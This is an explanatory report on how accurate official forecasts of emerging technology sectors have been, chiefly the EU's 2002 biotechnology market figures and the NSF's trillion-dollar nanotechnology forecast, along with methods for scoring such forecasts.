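# How accurate government forecasts of emerging technology sectors have been

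## What counts as a government forecast, and how can it be scored?

A government forecast is a dated, quantified statement about a future outcome that a government body makes, commissions or adopts as its own. Governments regularly publish such forecasts for new technologies. A ministry may announce that an industry that barely exists today will employ 100,000 people in twenty years, or that the world will soon spend a trillion dollars a year on its products. Officials use these figures to argue for research budgets, to choose which industries to support, and sometimes to decide how strictly to regulate them.

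Technology forecasting as an organised discipline has military origins. The US National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) traces it to *Toward New Horizons*, a survey that a group under Theodore von Karman wrote for the US Army Air Forces in 1945. The RAND Corporation, a research institute that began work for the Air Force soon afterwards, developed the Delphi survey, in which experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, read a summary of the group's answers and may then revise their own. Other forecasters extend past trends or build models. The 2010 report defines a technology forecast as a prediction of when a machine, material or technique will arrive, how well it will perform or how fast it will spread. Economic ministries also forecast monetary values, which this definition leaves out and which cause much of the difficulty.

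### Forecasts, targets, scenarios and borrowed figures

A target is an outcome that a government says it will try to bring about, which may differ from what it expects. For example, the European Commission, the EU's executive, wants the EU to make 20% of the world's cutting-edge and sustainable microchips, by value, in 2030. *The EU's strategy for microchips* (2025), a report by the EU's external auditors, the European Court of Auditors, compares that target with the Commission's own July 2024 forecast of 11.7%. The share was just under 10% in both 2019 and 2022. If it reaches exactly 11.7% in 2030, the Commission's forecast will have been correct, and scoring the 20% target as a prediction would wrongly count the shortfall of 8.3 percentage points as a forecasting error.

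Scenarios describe ways the future might go without claiming that any of them will happen. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) contains five, from "Slow Burn", where progress in artificial intelligence slows and disruption is modest, to "Take-Off", where AI outperforms human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The report describes them as tools for testing policy and does not assess how likely each one is, so nothing that happens in 2030 could prove them wrong.

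Scenarios that include numbers are easier to mistake for forecasts. In the International Energy Agency's *In a volatile world, energy security takes centre stage*, electric cars pass 50% of new car sales by 2035 in one scenario and level off at around 40% in another. The agency presents these as scenarios, "none of which is a forecast". A minister who quotes only the 50% figure is treating a scenario as a forecast.

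Governments also borrow figures from others. In a press release about quantum technology, the UK government wrote that "estimates show" it could raise productivity by 7% over two decades and create more than 100,000 jobs, an impact worth £212 billion. The £212 billion matches Oxford Economics' *Quantum Computing could boost UK productivity and GDP growth* (2025), which predicted a gain of "up to" that amount by 2045. The quantum computing company OQC published a table from the same research, which adds the condition that quantum computing becomes commercially viable by 2035. The government kept the "could" but left out the "up to" and the condition.

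*Advancing airborne autonomy*, a joint statement by the UK government and the drone industry, quotes the consultancy PwC's estimate that drones could contribute up to £45 billion to the UK economy by 2030, assuming "best-case" adoption. On the web page introducing the statement, the government similarly left out that assumption and wrote only that PwC thought drones could be worth £45 billion.

A borrowed figure counts as an official forecast if the government adopts it as its own. Officials do this when they write "estimates show" without naming a source, whatever reasons the figure's producers had for preferring a large number. If they write "PwC estimates" and keep the condition attached to the figure, they are reporting someone else's view. The wording also affects scoring, because an "up to" figure is a ceiling that a low outcome does not refute. If the government drops "up to", it has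 given a central estimate and can fairly be judged on it.

### What the figures measure

The quantities in these announcements differ so much that the same firm can look tiny or enormous. For example, an invented company sells a million sensors a year at £2 each to carmakers, who put one in each car they sell for £20,000. The company spends £1.2 million a year on materials and services from other firms. It also received a £1 million public grant, which officials credit with £3 million of benefits.

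| Quantity | What it means | The sensor firm |
|---|---|---|
| Market size | Yearly sales of a defined set of products or services | £2 million |
| Enabled-product revenue | Full sales value of every product that contains the technology, however small its part | £20 billion |
| Gross value added (GVA) | Output minus the inputs bought to produce it; the contribution to GDP | £0.8 million |
| Valuation | What investors would pay for the company | £30 million, say |
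| Total addressable market | Sales if every possible customer bought | £100 million a year, if 50 million cars could carry a sensor |
| Jobs | People in work, at the firm alone or at its suppliers too | 12, or more with suppliers |
| Benefit-cost ratio | Estimated benefits of a programme divided by its cost to the public | 3 |

Enabled-product revenue here is 25,000 times GVA, for one firm in one year. No fixed rate converts one to the other, because the ratio depends on the prices of the part and the product that contains it. Adding sensor sales to car sales also counts the sensor twice, because the car's price includes it. GVA avoids this by subtracting the cost of the goods and services each firm buys in. A valuation measures a firm's worth at one moment and reflects the profits investors expect over many years, so it can halve while sales hold steady. The benefit-cost ratio has no currency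 unit, and it depends on additionality, the share of an outcome that would not have happened without the programme. If the firm would have earned half of those benefits without the grant, the ratio falls from 3 to 1.5.

Real announcements about quantum technology show the same spread. *Ambitious quantum computing mission officially funded as part of the Industrial Strategy*, from the trade association techUK, cites a global quantum market of £137 billion by 2040 and a contribution from quantum computing of £11 billion to UK GDP, with 126,100 jobs, by 2045. Oxford Economics' £212 billion is also a figure for quantum computing's contribution to UK GDP in 2045, but it is about nineteen times as large. Presumably the £11 billion covers the firms that make and sell quantum computing, while the £212 billion counts gains in every industry that uses it.

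The government's press release linked 100,000 jobs to the £212 billion, or about £2 million a job. But IBM's *Quantum computing could boost UK productivity and GDP growth*, which reproduces Oxford Economics' findings, gives GVA per worker in the UK quantum sector as £128,020. The press release's two figures therefore almost certainly cover different groups of people.

Governments sometimes cite a figure without stating what it measures. In the UK government's *Digital and Technologies Sector Plan*, a minister praised "our £1 trillion tech ecosystem". Oxford Economics equates £212 billion with 7% of the UK economy, which implies a total of roughly £3 trillion, so £1 trillion of yearly output would make tech a third of the economy. The figure is far more plausible as a combined valuation, which isn't comparable with a GDP forecast.

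### Scoring a quantity

When a forecast and its outcome measure the same thing, the simplest score is the forecast divided by the outcome. If the outcome is 100, a forecast of 200 has a ratio of 2 and a forecast of 50 has a ratio of 0.5. Both forecasts are off by a factor of two, in opposite directions.

Ordinary percentage error obscures this, since it gives the high forecast an error of 100% and the low one an error of 50%. A forecast that is too low can never be more than 100% wrong unless it is negative, while one that is too high has no limit. Tofallis (2021) points out in *A better measure of relative prediction accuracy for model selection* that people who choose between forecasting methods by average percentage error therefore systematically choose methods that forecast too low. Percentage error is a poor measure for testing whether officials forecast too high, because it exaggerates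 overestimates.

Tofallis's remedy is to take the logarithm of the ratio:

signed log error = ln(forecast ÷ outcome)

A score of zero means the forecast was exact, a positive score means it was too high, and a negative score means it was too low. A forecast of twice the outcome scores +0.69, half the outcome scores −0.69, and ten times the outcome scores +2.3.

The median of the signed errors in a set of forecasts measures bias, and the median of the same errors without their signs measures the typical size of a miss. A ministry that forecast double the actual outcome in one case and half of it in another has no bias and a typical error of a factor of two. Medians work better than means here because one very large miss can dominate a mean. *Measures of Model Performance Based On the Log Accuracy Ratio*, a paper on space weather forecasts by Morley, Brito and Welling, gives an example in which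 six percentage errors of 5, 3, 10, 2, 5 and 120 average 24. Reducing the last error to 30 lowers the average to 9, while the median remains 5.

The formula can't score a forecast when the outcome is zero, and new technologies do sometimes sell nothing. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), which scored language models' predictions of how many students complete academic programmes, found zeros in 209 of 608 cases and added one to both forecast and outcome before dividing. This works for counts of people, but with money the score depends on the unit. If the forecast was £10 billion and the outcome was zero, the score is 2.4 when the sums are in billions and 23 when they are in pounds. It is better to list such a case separately as a total miss.

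### How small errors in growth become large ones

Many market forecasts can be reduced to a starting value and a compound annual growth rate (CAGR), the constant yearly rate that would turn the starting value into the ending value. CAGR equals (end ÷ start)^(1/years) − 1.

An invented market worth 10 reaches 10 × 1.3¹⁰, or about 138, after ten years of growth at 30% a year. At 20% it reaches about 62. A forecaster who expected 30% when the truth was 20% has a ratio of 2.2 and a signed log error of +0.80. After three years the two figures would have been 22 and 17, a difference few people would have considered serious. The log error grows by 0.08 every year, so dividing it by the number of years gives a rough way to compare forecasts with different horizons. If the mistake is instead in the starting value, and the market was really worth 8, every later figure is a quarter too high and the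 log error stays the same.

Whether +0.80 is a bad score depends on how well someone without expertise could have done. Forecasters call accuracy relative to such a reference prediction "skill". In the invented market, assuming no change would have given a forecast of 10 and a score of −1.82, much worse than the 30% forecaster's. Extending past growth of, say, 22% would have given a forecast of 73 and a score of +0.17, much better. An official forecast must be more accurate than an extension of the existing trend to add anything to it.

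### Conditions for a fair test

Scoring a forecast means little unless the forecast and the outcome share the same definition, year, territory, currency and price base. The EU's share of chips in 2020, for example, can be measured in three ways. The EU had about 9% of global manufacturing capacity. The Commission's baseline for its target was 10%, but the European Court of Auditors found that this counted the revenues of companies with headquarters in the EU, across the whole value chain and wherever they made their chips. The EU made no chips at 5 nanometres, the cutting edge at the time, since the only two manufacturers were in Taiwan and South Korea. The choice of measure could make the same forecast right or wrong, and any forecast above zero would have an infinite percentage error against the third. The comparison of 20% with 11.7% is also loose, because the target concerns cutting-edge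 production and the forecast concerns share of revenue across the value chain.

Inflation and exchange rates can make an accurate forecast look wrong. If inflation runs at 3% a year, an exactly right ten-year forecast in constant prices looks 26% too low when compared with an outcome in current prices. Changes in the exchange rate can similarly distort the score of a dollar forecast for a market that sells in euros. Where the forecaster's price base and exchange rate are on record, it is fair to convert the outcome to the same terms. Where they are not, a range of scores is more honest than a single one.

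Forecasts of events can be scored by whether and when the event happened, but only if the forecaster described something an observer could recognise. The National Research Council committee distinguished a "vision", such as the end of the petrol engine in passenger cars, from a "signpost", such as a battery on sale that beats petrol on energy per unit of mass, energy per unit of volume and price. The UK government's hope that commercial drones will be "commonplace" by 2030 is a vision. Oxford Economics' condition that quantum computing becomes commercially viable by 2035 is closer to a signpost, but someone would have to decide whether one paying customer is enough or whether the machines must make a profit without subsidy.

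A forecast of a recognisable event is scored by the gap in years between the forecast date and the actual date. An event forecast for 2035 that has still not happened in 2040 is at least five years late, and it should stay in the sample with that minimum. Leaving out such events would make the forecasts look more accurate than they were, because the events with the longest delays are the most likely to be missing.

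### Why few figures are ever checked

Some of the reasons are practical. Definitions change between forecast and outcome, as with the chip baseline, so anyone scoring the forecast later has to rebuild a category that statisticians no longer use. Agencies also close, as when the US Congress shut its own Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, and the staff who know how a number was calculated leave.

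The National Research Council committee argued that a forecast can succeed without being accurate if it leads to better decisions than people would have made without it. That seems right for a warning, which may prevent the thing it warns of. The argument is weaker for a market size in a funding announcement, because the size of the number is the reason for the decision. But the committee conceded that people can only tell whether a decision was good by looking back.

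Governments rarely make anyone responsible for checking their past forecasts. The European Commission's 2013 chip strategy aimed to reverse the decline in the EU's share of world supply. European capacity grew by 63% between 2012 and 2022, but capacity elsewhere grew faster and the share fell. The Commission drew some lessons from that strategy when it wrote the successor, the Chips Act of 2022, but did not fully evaluate it, citing the urgency of the chip shortage. EU auditors responded that a review was already overdue, because much of the 2013 strategy had run only to 2020. The Chips Act set nine indicators for its research arm, none with a target value.

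Private forecasters sometimes return to their subject. PwC's *Skies Without Limits v3.0* (2024) follows the UK drone industry from 2021 to 2024 through the experience of ten organisations. This is useful, but testing the £45 billion figure would require a national total on the same definition. Auditors scrutinised the EU's 11.7% figure because they came across it while examining industrial policy.

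## How did official biotechnology forecasts turn out?

Modern biotechnology is the use of cells, molecules and genes to produce goods and services. It dates from the early 1970s, when scientists learned to splice DNA from one organism into another. Its best-known products are biologics, which are medicines made by living cells. Brewers and cheesemakers have used living organisms for far longer, and forecasts that include their work give a much bigger market.

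In *Life sciences and biotechnology* (2002), a strategy running to 2010, the European Commission wrote that, on "some estimates", the European biotechnology market could exceed €100 billion by 2005. It also wrote that global markets could exceed €2,000 billion by 2010, "including sectors where life sciences and biotechnology constitute a major portion" of new technology. Both count as official forecasts because the Commission used them to argue that Europe should stop hesitating.

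### How the Commission reached €2,000 billion

The Commission showed how it calculated the global figure in a box beside the text. The largest item is a €1,500 billion market in 2010 for "sustainable industrial and environmental technology". The Commission took this from UK government data and labelled it "only partly biotech", but did not estimate how large the biotech part was. Environmental technology accounted for only €90–120 billion of the €1,500 billion.

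The other item is the world market for all medicines, including conventional pills. The Commission started from €506 billion for 2004, which it credited to the market research firm IMS Health, and assumed a constant increase to €818 billion in 2010, which works out at 8.3% a year. The strategy appeared in January 2002, so even the starting value was a forecast.

The two items total €2,318 billion, which the Commission presented as "above" €2,000 billion. The Commission was most careful about agriculture, which it left out because it thought the value of genetically modified crops too hard to predict. It gave only the area farmers had planted, 28 million hectares in 1998 and 53 million in 2001.

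About 65% of the total is therefore a market that the Commission described as only partly biotech, and the other 35% is mostly ordinary drugs. This count is looser than enabled-product revenue, a measure also common in nanotechnology forecasts, because many of these products contained no biotechnology. The day after the launch, the trade news site Just Food reported that the biotech industries could be worth €2 trillion by 2010, without mentioning that the number covered whole sectors.

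The medicines forecast of €818 billion looks 50% too high, a signed log error of +0.42. *Recent Technological and Intellectual Property Trends in Antibody–Drug Conjugate Research* reports that worldwide sales of biologics were $129 billion in 2010, or 18% of the drug market. That implies a total market of about $717 billion, or €540 billion at the 2010 exchange rate of roughly $1.33 per euro.

But the euro was worth only about $0.87 when the strategy came out, judging by the conversions in Just Food's article. At that rate, €818 billion is $712 billion, within 1% of the outcome. IMS Health probably worked in dollars. If so, the Commission's extrapolation was almost exact, and the whole error came from the euro's later rise. The two totals may not cover the same products, so part of the match could be luck.

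Sales of biologics were between €97 billion and €148 billion in 2010, depending on which of the two exchange rates is used. The headline figure of €2,000 billion was 13 to 21 times as large, so a reader who took it for biotechnology's own sales would have been far off. The Commission never forecast worldwide sales of biotech products, so the gap isn't a forecasting error in the usual sense. Counting industrial products such as enzymes and biofuels would narrow it somewhat, but that item can't be scored without a breakdown of the €1,500 billion.

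### Europe's €100 billion

The European forecast should have looked odd when it came out. Just Food put Europe's biotech sector at €7–8 billion, about a third the size of the American one, so it would have had to grow by roughly 90% a year for four years to pass €100 billion by 2005. The forecast must have covered much more than the sales of biotech companies, but the Commission gave neither a definition nor a source where it quoted the figure.

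The forecast is most often compared with an outcome of €19 billion. That figure comes from a survey for the industry's trade association, EuropaBio, summarised in Eurofound's *Biomedical healthcare industry* (2005). The survey covered 1,976 companies with about 94,000 employees in the fifteen countries then in the EU, plus Norway and Switzerland. One sentence in Eurofound's article dates the figures to 1993, but its tables give 2003, which must be right because more than half of the healthcare companies in the survey had started since 2000.

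European companies' revenue is a poor measure of the European market because it includes a Danish firm's exports to Japan but excludes an American firm's sales in Paris. The European Commission's *Competitiveness of the European biotechnology industry* (2007) reports that, for the 2006 edition of the EuropaBio study, the consultancy Critical I counted only firms whose main business depends on biology as biotech companies. This left out the large drug and chemical companies that also sell biotech products.

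Estimates of company revenue also disagree. Lab News' *Breaking the mould* (2005) puts the world total at nearly $55 billion in 2004 and Europe's share at 14%, or about €6 billion, a third of the EuropaBio figure for the year before. Company revenue and product sales still differ widely. The accounting firm EY (2026) puts the biotech industry's revenue in 2025 at $232 billion, while La Merie Publishing (2026), which adds up the sales of individual products, counts nearly $380 billion for branded antibodies and proteins alone. Much of the difference presumably comes from the sales of large drug makers such as Roche, which sold more than $53 billion of these medicines.

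A better comparison comes from Bio4EU, a 2005–2007 study by the Commission's Joint Research Centre, requested by the European Parliament. In *Consequences, Opportunities and Challenges of Modern Biotechnology for Europe*, Papatryfon, Zika and colleagues (2007) put EU sales of biological medicines at €11 billion, or 9% of the drug market. Vaccines made with spliced DNA added €259 million, and biotech-based diagnostic tests €1.7 billion. These product sales total about €13 billion and match the forecast's place, year and currency. They cover only health, but based on the Commission's competitiveness paper, biotech inputs to farming and food, such as feed additives and veterinary products, would add roughly €3.0–5.6 billion.

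| Possible outcome for "over €100 billion" | Amount | Forecast ÷ outcome | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue of European biotech companies, 2003 | €19 billion | 5.3 | Company revenue, two years early, with Norway and Switzerland |
| EU sales of biotech medicines, vaccines and tests, 2005 | €13 billion | 7.7 | Health only |
| The same, plus biotech inputs to farming and food | €16–19 billion | 5.4–6.3 | No industrial products; farming data probably from 2002 |
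| EU value added that involves biotechnology at any stage, 2002 | about €130–150 billion | 0.7–0.8 | Value added instead of sales; counts foods at full value |

None of these comparisons is exactly like for like. The third row comes closest to what most people mean by a market, and by that measure the forecast was five to six times too high. The ratios are minimums because the Commission wrote "over" €100 billion. Including industrial products would lower them, but those products would need more than €80 billion in revenue to make the forecast right.

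### How biotechnology reached 1.56% of the economy

On the last row's measure, Europe had passed €100 billion three years early. *Consequences, Opportunities and Challenges of Modern Biotechnology for Europe*, the Bio4EU synthesis report (Zika, Papatryfon and colleagues, 2007), estimates that 1.43–1.69% of the EU's gross value added involves modern biotechnology at some point. With an EU economy of roughly €9 trillion in 2002, that is about €130–150 billion.

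The total has four parts. Makers of biotech medicines, vaccines and tests contributed 0.04% of GVA, suppliers of products such as breeding stock and feed additives 0.01–0.02%, and industrial uses, such as enzymes in detergents and textile finishing, 0.08%. These three add up to 0.13–0.14%. The fourth part, 1.3–1.55%, comes from the farms and food companies that use the suppliers' products, so more than nine-tenths of the estimate is ordinary farming and food processing.

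Zika and colleagues explain in a footnote that they credited biotechnology with 100% of the value of every product in which it plays a part, even a supporting one, so the full value of a pig counts if its feed contained a biotech enzyme. They compared the resulting share with the shares of whole sectors such as agriculture (1.79%), but the comparison is partly circular because much of what they had counted was agriculture.

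There is a reasonable argument for counting the value biotechnology creates in other industries. Commission officials pointed out in the competitiveness paper that biotech firms' inventions create more value there than in the firms themselves, which is probably true. But crediting biotechnology with the full value of those industries' products overstates its contribution. Bio4EU found that industrial biotechnology raises labour productivity by 10–20% compared with conventional processes. If a textile worker switches from chemicals to enzymes, the extra output is 10–20% of what the worker would have produced anyway, but the 100% rule credits the enzymes with all of the worker's output.

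Job counts also depend on what is counted as biotechnology. Europe's dedicated biotech companies employed 96,500 people. The Commission's competitiveness paper also gives a figure of 1.5 million people working in manufacturing processes that use modern biotechnology, excluding drugs and chemicals. About 48,000 of them finished textiles with enzymes. Papatryfon and colleagues assumed that some of the jobs biotechnology created had replaced existing ones, and thought its main effect on employment was better-qualified work.

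### What the Commission checked in 2007

The European Commission reviewed its strategy in April 2007, halfway through the strategy's term and after the 2005 forecast had come due. Its *Mid term review of the Strategy on Life Sciences and Biotechnology* (2007) gives biotechnology's share of GVA as "about 1.56%", the midpoint of the Bio4EU range, but omits the range and the 100% rule. The Commission also noted that, despite many successful start-ups, biotechnology was "not yet a sizeable and sustainable industry" in Europe. The review's discussion of biotechnology's economic contribution does not compare these findings with the forecast €100 billion.

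The Commission nevertheless judged the strategy a success. Its evidence was mostly activity: research programmes, regional clusters, national biotech plans and support from interested organisations. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2007), which lies behind the review, assesses each of the 30 actions. It acknowledges that some, for example in education, were so broad that they were difficult to evaluate. It reports that a search of the EU's school education projects for 2000 to 2006 found none on biotechnology, yet it marks the education action "successfully implemented".

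This check shows whether officials did what they had promised, but not whether the market grew as forecast. Every action on the list could earn a good mark even if the sector missed its forecast by a factor of five. However, the Commission also paid for Bio4EU, which contains the sales data needed to test the forecast.

### Earlier American attempts

US agencies had also struggled to define biotechnology two decades earlier. Michels, Briggs and Greenblatt (1984), in *International Developments in Biotechnology and Their Possible Impact*, projected American consumption of certain chemicals to 2000 for the US International Trade Commission. They defined biotechnology as the use of microorganisms to make chemical products. This definition excluded wine and cheese but included antibiotics and vitamins made by long-established fermentation methods. It also excluded the genetic improvement of plants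 and animals, which the European Commission later put at the centre of its agricultural section.

The report's projections used linear regression, which fits a straight line to data. Its US tables cover only 1979 to 1983, when consumption of antibiotics, biologicals, hormones and vitamins rose from $4.0 billion to $6.5 billion. A straight line through those two values reaches about $17 billion in 2000, while compound growth at the equivalent rate of 13% a year gives about $51 billion. These figures are illustrations, not the agency's results, but they show that the choice between two standard assumptions could change the forecast threefold. Five years of data were too few to show which assumption was better. They also contained almost no information about genetically engineered drugs, since the first, human insulin, was approved only in 1982.

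Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) was more cautious. Its 1984 report, *Commercial Biotechnology*, separated "old" biotechnology, such as ordinary winemaking, from "new" biotechnology, such as using genetically modified yeast to make stronger wine. In *Biotechnology in a Global Economy* (1991), the OTA concluded that "many early claims about biotechnology, seen in retrospect, were premature," because companies had brought out products more slowly than people had thought possible.

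Investors had been even more impatient. When Genentech first sold shares to the public in 1980, the price rose from $35 to $89 in twenty minutes, two years before regulators approved the first genetically engineered drug. The Office also insisted that biotechnology "is not an industry" but a set of techniques that existing industries use. If so, any estimate of its market size depends on how much of those industries the forecaster includes. In 1991 the Office predicted that biotechnology's effect on the world economy would "certainly grow", which was correct but too vague to deserve much credit.

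### Was there a biotech revolution?

In the 2000s, a group of British researchers argued that policymakers had misunderstood how biotechnology develops. Nightingale and Martin (2004), in *The myth of the biotech revolution*, found that a range of indicators of medical research output had failed to keep pace with spending on research and development. If biotechnology had transformed drug discovery, output per pound should have risen, but it fell. They concluded that the technology was spreading slowly and incrementally, as earlier technologies had. Hopkins, Martin and colleagues (2007) extended the argument to clinical and organisational change under the same title. The University of Sussex's summary of the 2007 paper contrasts the slow arrival of significant new products with the "wildly optimistic expectations of governments and others".

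Bio4EU's data fit this account quite well. More than twenty years after the approval of engineered insulin, biologics made up 9% of EU drug sales and numbered about 140 worldwide. Papatryfon and colleagues also reported that engineered insulin and the engineered hepatitis B vaccine appeared to offer no additional health benefit over the products they replaced. Antibodies against non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, a blood cancer, and tests for HIV drug resistance did better, and both seemed to be worth their cost.

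Niosi and McKelvey (2018), in *Relating business model innovations and innovation cascades*, replied that those who call the revolution a myth have missed the point. They see biotechnology as an "innovation cascade", a long series of radical innovations that make further ones possible. For example, genetics and computing together produced ever cheaper machines for reading DNA. They cite patent data from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, showing that 11 countries had 74 biotechnology patents in total in 1980 and 49 countries had almost 11,000 in 2013. But patents are a weak answer to a complaint about results per pound, because research spending rose too. Niosi and McKelvey also argue that cascades make the future less predictable. If they are right, that is a reason to distrust any forecast of the market for such a technology by a given date.

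Sales are better evidence for their side. Biologics' share of the world drug market rose from 18% in 2010 to 28% in 2018, when their sales were $243 billion. *Biosimilars*, a paper on cheaper copies of these drugs, gives a consistent 2011 figure of $142 billion, or 19% of the market. By 2024, annual sales of antibodies alone had reached $267 billion, according to *Technological advancements in antibody-based therapeutics for treatment of diseases*. In Germany, antibodies' share of net spending on the 30 top-selling drugs rose from 10% in 2010 to 38% in 2021, according to *Critical analysis of the prescription and evaluation of monoclonal antibodies*.

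The two sides partly measure different things. Nightingale and Martin asked what research spending produced and how fast, whereas sales also depend on price. Antibodies are expensive, so a drug can earn billions without showing that drug discovery has become more efficient. The sceptics can therefore be right about the pace of change even though the market later became enormous. Pace is the right measure for judging the 2002 forecasts because the Commission attached dates to its numbers.

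On that test, the forecast dates were much too early. World sales of biologics in 2010 were about €97 billion at that year's exchange rate, roughly what the Commission had suggested Europe alone might reach by 2005. The five largest European countries accounted for 17% of world sales in 2020. If they kept that share in 2025, they bought about €55 billion of the antibodies and proteins that La Merie Publishing counts. Smaller countries and other biotech products would add to this, but Europe's sales of biological medicines alone may still not have reached €100 billion twenty years after the forecast date.

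## Did nanotechnology become a trillion-dollar market?

Nanotechnology is the engineering of matter at a scale of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre), where materials can behave differently than they do in bulk. Examples include carbon nanotubes, tiny cylinders that can strengthen plastics, and the fatty particles that carry mRNA vaccines into cells. In September 2000 the US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's academic research, held a workshop on how the technology would affect society. The workshop's report, *Societal Implications of Nanoscience and Nanotechnology* (2001), contains the field's most famous forecast, that the worldwide market for nanotechnology products would reach $1 trillion a year within 10 to 15 years.

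Mihail Roco, the NSF adviser who co-edited the report, had proposed the National Nanotechnology Initiative to the White House in 1999. This federal programme coordinates American research in the field. Roco repeated the trillion-dollar estimate in papers for a decade, and others used it too. According to Nanowerk's *Nanotechnology market forecasts* (2010), a trillion-dollar market by 2015 still seemed to be the standard argument for funding any nanotechnology project. The estimate counts as an official forecast because the NSF itself cited it when publicising a later study that seemed to confirm it.

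### How the NSF reached a trillion

The trillion-dollar forecast is a sum of estimates for separate industries. The workshop report gives about $340 billion a year for materials and manufacturing processes, $300 billion for semiconductors, $180 billion for medicines, $100 billion for catalysts in oil refining and chemicals, and $70 billion for aerospace. These add up to $990 billion. The medicines figure is based on the assumption that about half of all drug production would depend on nanotechnology.

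In *International Strategy for Nanotechnology Research and Development* (2001), Roco wrote that the estimate used information from industry. In *The long view of nanotechnology development* (2011), he traced it to conversations between 1997 and 1999 with leading experts at large companies in the US, Japan and Europe. These experts knew what their laboratories were working on but were less able to predict what customers would buy fifteen years later, and their employers stood to gain from public research.

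Roco used the sales forecast to estimate jobs. He assumed that each worker would produce $0.5 million a year, which he called relatively large, so $1 trillion of output would need 2 million workers. He divided these workers among regions according to each region's share of nanotechnology instrument purchases, using the sales of one company, Digital-Veeco, which made microscopes that image surfaces almost atom by atom. American customers accounted for 40–45% of its market, so the US would need 0.8–0.9 million of the workers. Europe, with 15–20%, would need 0.3–0.4 million.

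By 2011 Roco thought the jobs forecast was holding up, because he estimated that 400,000 people worldwide had worked in nanotechnology in 2008. But his table lists 60,000 workers and $30 billion of products for 2000, 400,000 workers and $200 billion for 2008, and 2 million workers and $1 trillion for 2015, which is exactly $500,000 per worker in each of those years. He almost certainly calculated the jobs from the sales, in which case the jobs figures are not evidence that the sales forecast was right.

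The 2011 paper gives two figures for the American share of the 2015 forecast, $800 billion in the text and $400 billion in the table. The table also lists 800,000 American workers, who would produce $400 billion at the same ratio of $500,000 each. The table is therefore probably right, and the $800 billion looks like a mix-up with the number of workers.

The consultancy Cientifica made a bigger mistake in its white paper *Half Way to the Trillion Dollar Market*. It wrote that the NSF had predicted "over 200 million workers", a hundred times the real figure. With that many workers, a trillion-dollar market would mean $5,000 of output per worker a year. The largest number in Roco's papers is 7 million, in *Broader societal issues of nanotechnology* (2003), and it includes 2.5 jobs in related areas for each nanotechnology worker, a ratio he took from information technology. Cientifica gave no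 reason for its figure, and the most likely explanation is that someone added two zeros by accident. The journalist Michael Berger quoted the passage in Nanowerk's *Debunking the trillion dollar nanotechnology market size hype* and called it a reasonable start, without noticing the error.

### What counted as a nanotechnology product

Roco's description of the $1 trillion changed. In 2001 it was the value of products "affected by nanotechnology". In 2003 it was the impact of products in which nanotechnology would "play a key role". In *National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2007) he wrote of "products incorporating nanotechnology". When he checked the forecast in 2011, he counted products with nanotechnology "as the key component". The NSF's press notice about the later study, reproduced in Lab Manager's *Market Report on Emerging Nanotechnology Now Available*, referred only to a "global nanotechnology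 market" of $1 trillion.

These descriptions cover different ranges of products. A car with a nanoparticle coating on its bumper contains nanotechnology, but the coating is not its key component. In the 2011 paper, a table headed "US" gives Roco's estimates that nanotechnology affected $90 billion of semiconductors, $35 billion of catalysts and $70 billion of medicines in 2010, a total of $195 billion for three industries. Yet for all American products with nanotechnology as the key component, he gave $80 billion in 2008 and a market researcher's estimate of $91 billion in 2009. At his growth rate of 25% a year, the 2008 figure would have reached only $125 billion by 2010.

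Even within semiconductors, the size of the nanotechnology market depends on the definition. Roco estimates $90 billion for all chips with features smaller than 100 nanometres, but $45 billion for only those that also use some new behaviour that appears only at that scale. The official American definition requires new properties as well as small size, so the lower estimate fits it better.

### Rival measures

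Lux Research, an advisory firm specialising in new technologies, produced most of the large estimates. *A Matter of Size* (2006), a National Research Council review of the federal programme, summarised the firm's 2004 report. Lux put worldwide sales of products containing nanotechnology at $158 billion in 2004, but 92% of this came from what it called established nanotechnology. These were decades-old processes that happen to produce nanoscale features, such as making strong alloys and zeolites, porous minerals that the chemical industry uses as catalysts. Emerging nanotechnology, the kind that governments were paying to develop, accounted for less than $13 billion.

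Lux predicted $2.6 trillion of product sales for 2014, equal to 15% of the world's manufacturing output. It expected nanotechnology to be in every computer and consumer electronics device, 23% of drugs and 21% of cars. According to Pharmaceutical Processing World, the firm interviewed more than 100 executives, researchers and academics working to commercialise nanotechnology, and modelled how nanotechnology products would compete with alternatives. The Council's committee said it "could not verify the basis" of the estimates.

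BCC Research, another market research company, counted only nanomaterials, the tools for working at the nanoscale, and small devices such as nanosensors. Its forecasts are around a hundred times smaller. PCI Magazine's *Study Forecasts High Growth for Global Nanotechnology Market* (2008) reported that BCC expected a world market of $27.0 billion by the end of 2013. BCC Research's *Nanotechnology* (2010) forecast just over $26 billion for 2015, so the company now expected a market of similar size about two years later.

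In a later edition, BCC Research estimated the market at $20.1 billion in 2011, 72% more than it had reported for 2009. In its 2010 edition, it had forecast growth of about 15% a year. The company probably revised its data or its definition between editions, so even the size of the narrowly defined market is very uncertain.

The US census also counts companies that mainly do nanotechnology research and development. In *Impact of the NNI on the U.S. economy*, written for the federal coordination office, Kiley (2022) reported that more than 3,700 such companies had $42 billion of revenue and over 171,000 employees in 2017. Companies may choose only one industry code, so a chipmaker that works at the nanoscale will usually appear under semiconductors. The census figure therefore measures a research industry and is a poor guide to sales of nanotechnology products.

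Kiley described the $42 billion as the annual impact of the federal initiative and noted that it exceeded the $38 billion the government had spent over twenty years. That description attributes all the companies' revenue to the programme, although some of the companies would have existed without it.

The initiative then commissioned a broader study from the Parnin Group, a consultancy. Kiley (2023), in *Small science, big impact on the U.S. economy*, reported its estimate of $67–83 billion for the US in 2022. The study added up the revenues of selected companies that made nanomaterials, nanoscale tools or products that contain them. It left out many large companies that make nanotechnology products alongside other products, in industries such as medicines, oil refining and cosmetics. Adding microelectronics and semiconductors raised the estimate to $268–297 billion.

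| What the figure covers | Place and year | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| NSF forecast: products that nanotechnology affects | World, 2011–2016 | $1 trillion |
| Lux: products containing established or emerging nanotechnology | World, 2004 | $158 billion |
| Lux: emerging nanotechnology only | World, 2004 | Under $13 billion |
| Lux: nano-enabled products | World, 2009 | $254 billion |
| Lux: nano-enabled products | World, 2013 | Over $1 trillion |
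| BCC Research: nanomaterials, tools and devices | World, 2011 | $20.1 billion |
| Census: companies mainly doing nanotechnology research | US, 2017 | $42 billion |
| Parnin: selected nanotechnology companies | US, 2022 | $67–83 billion |
| Parnin: the same, plus chips and microelectronics | US, 2022 | $268–297 billion |

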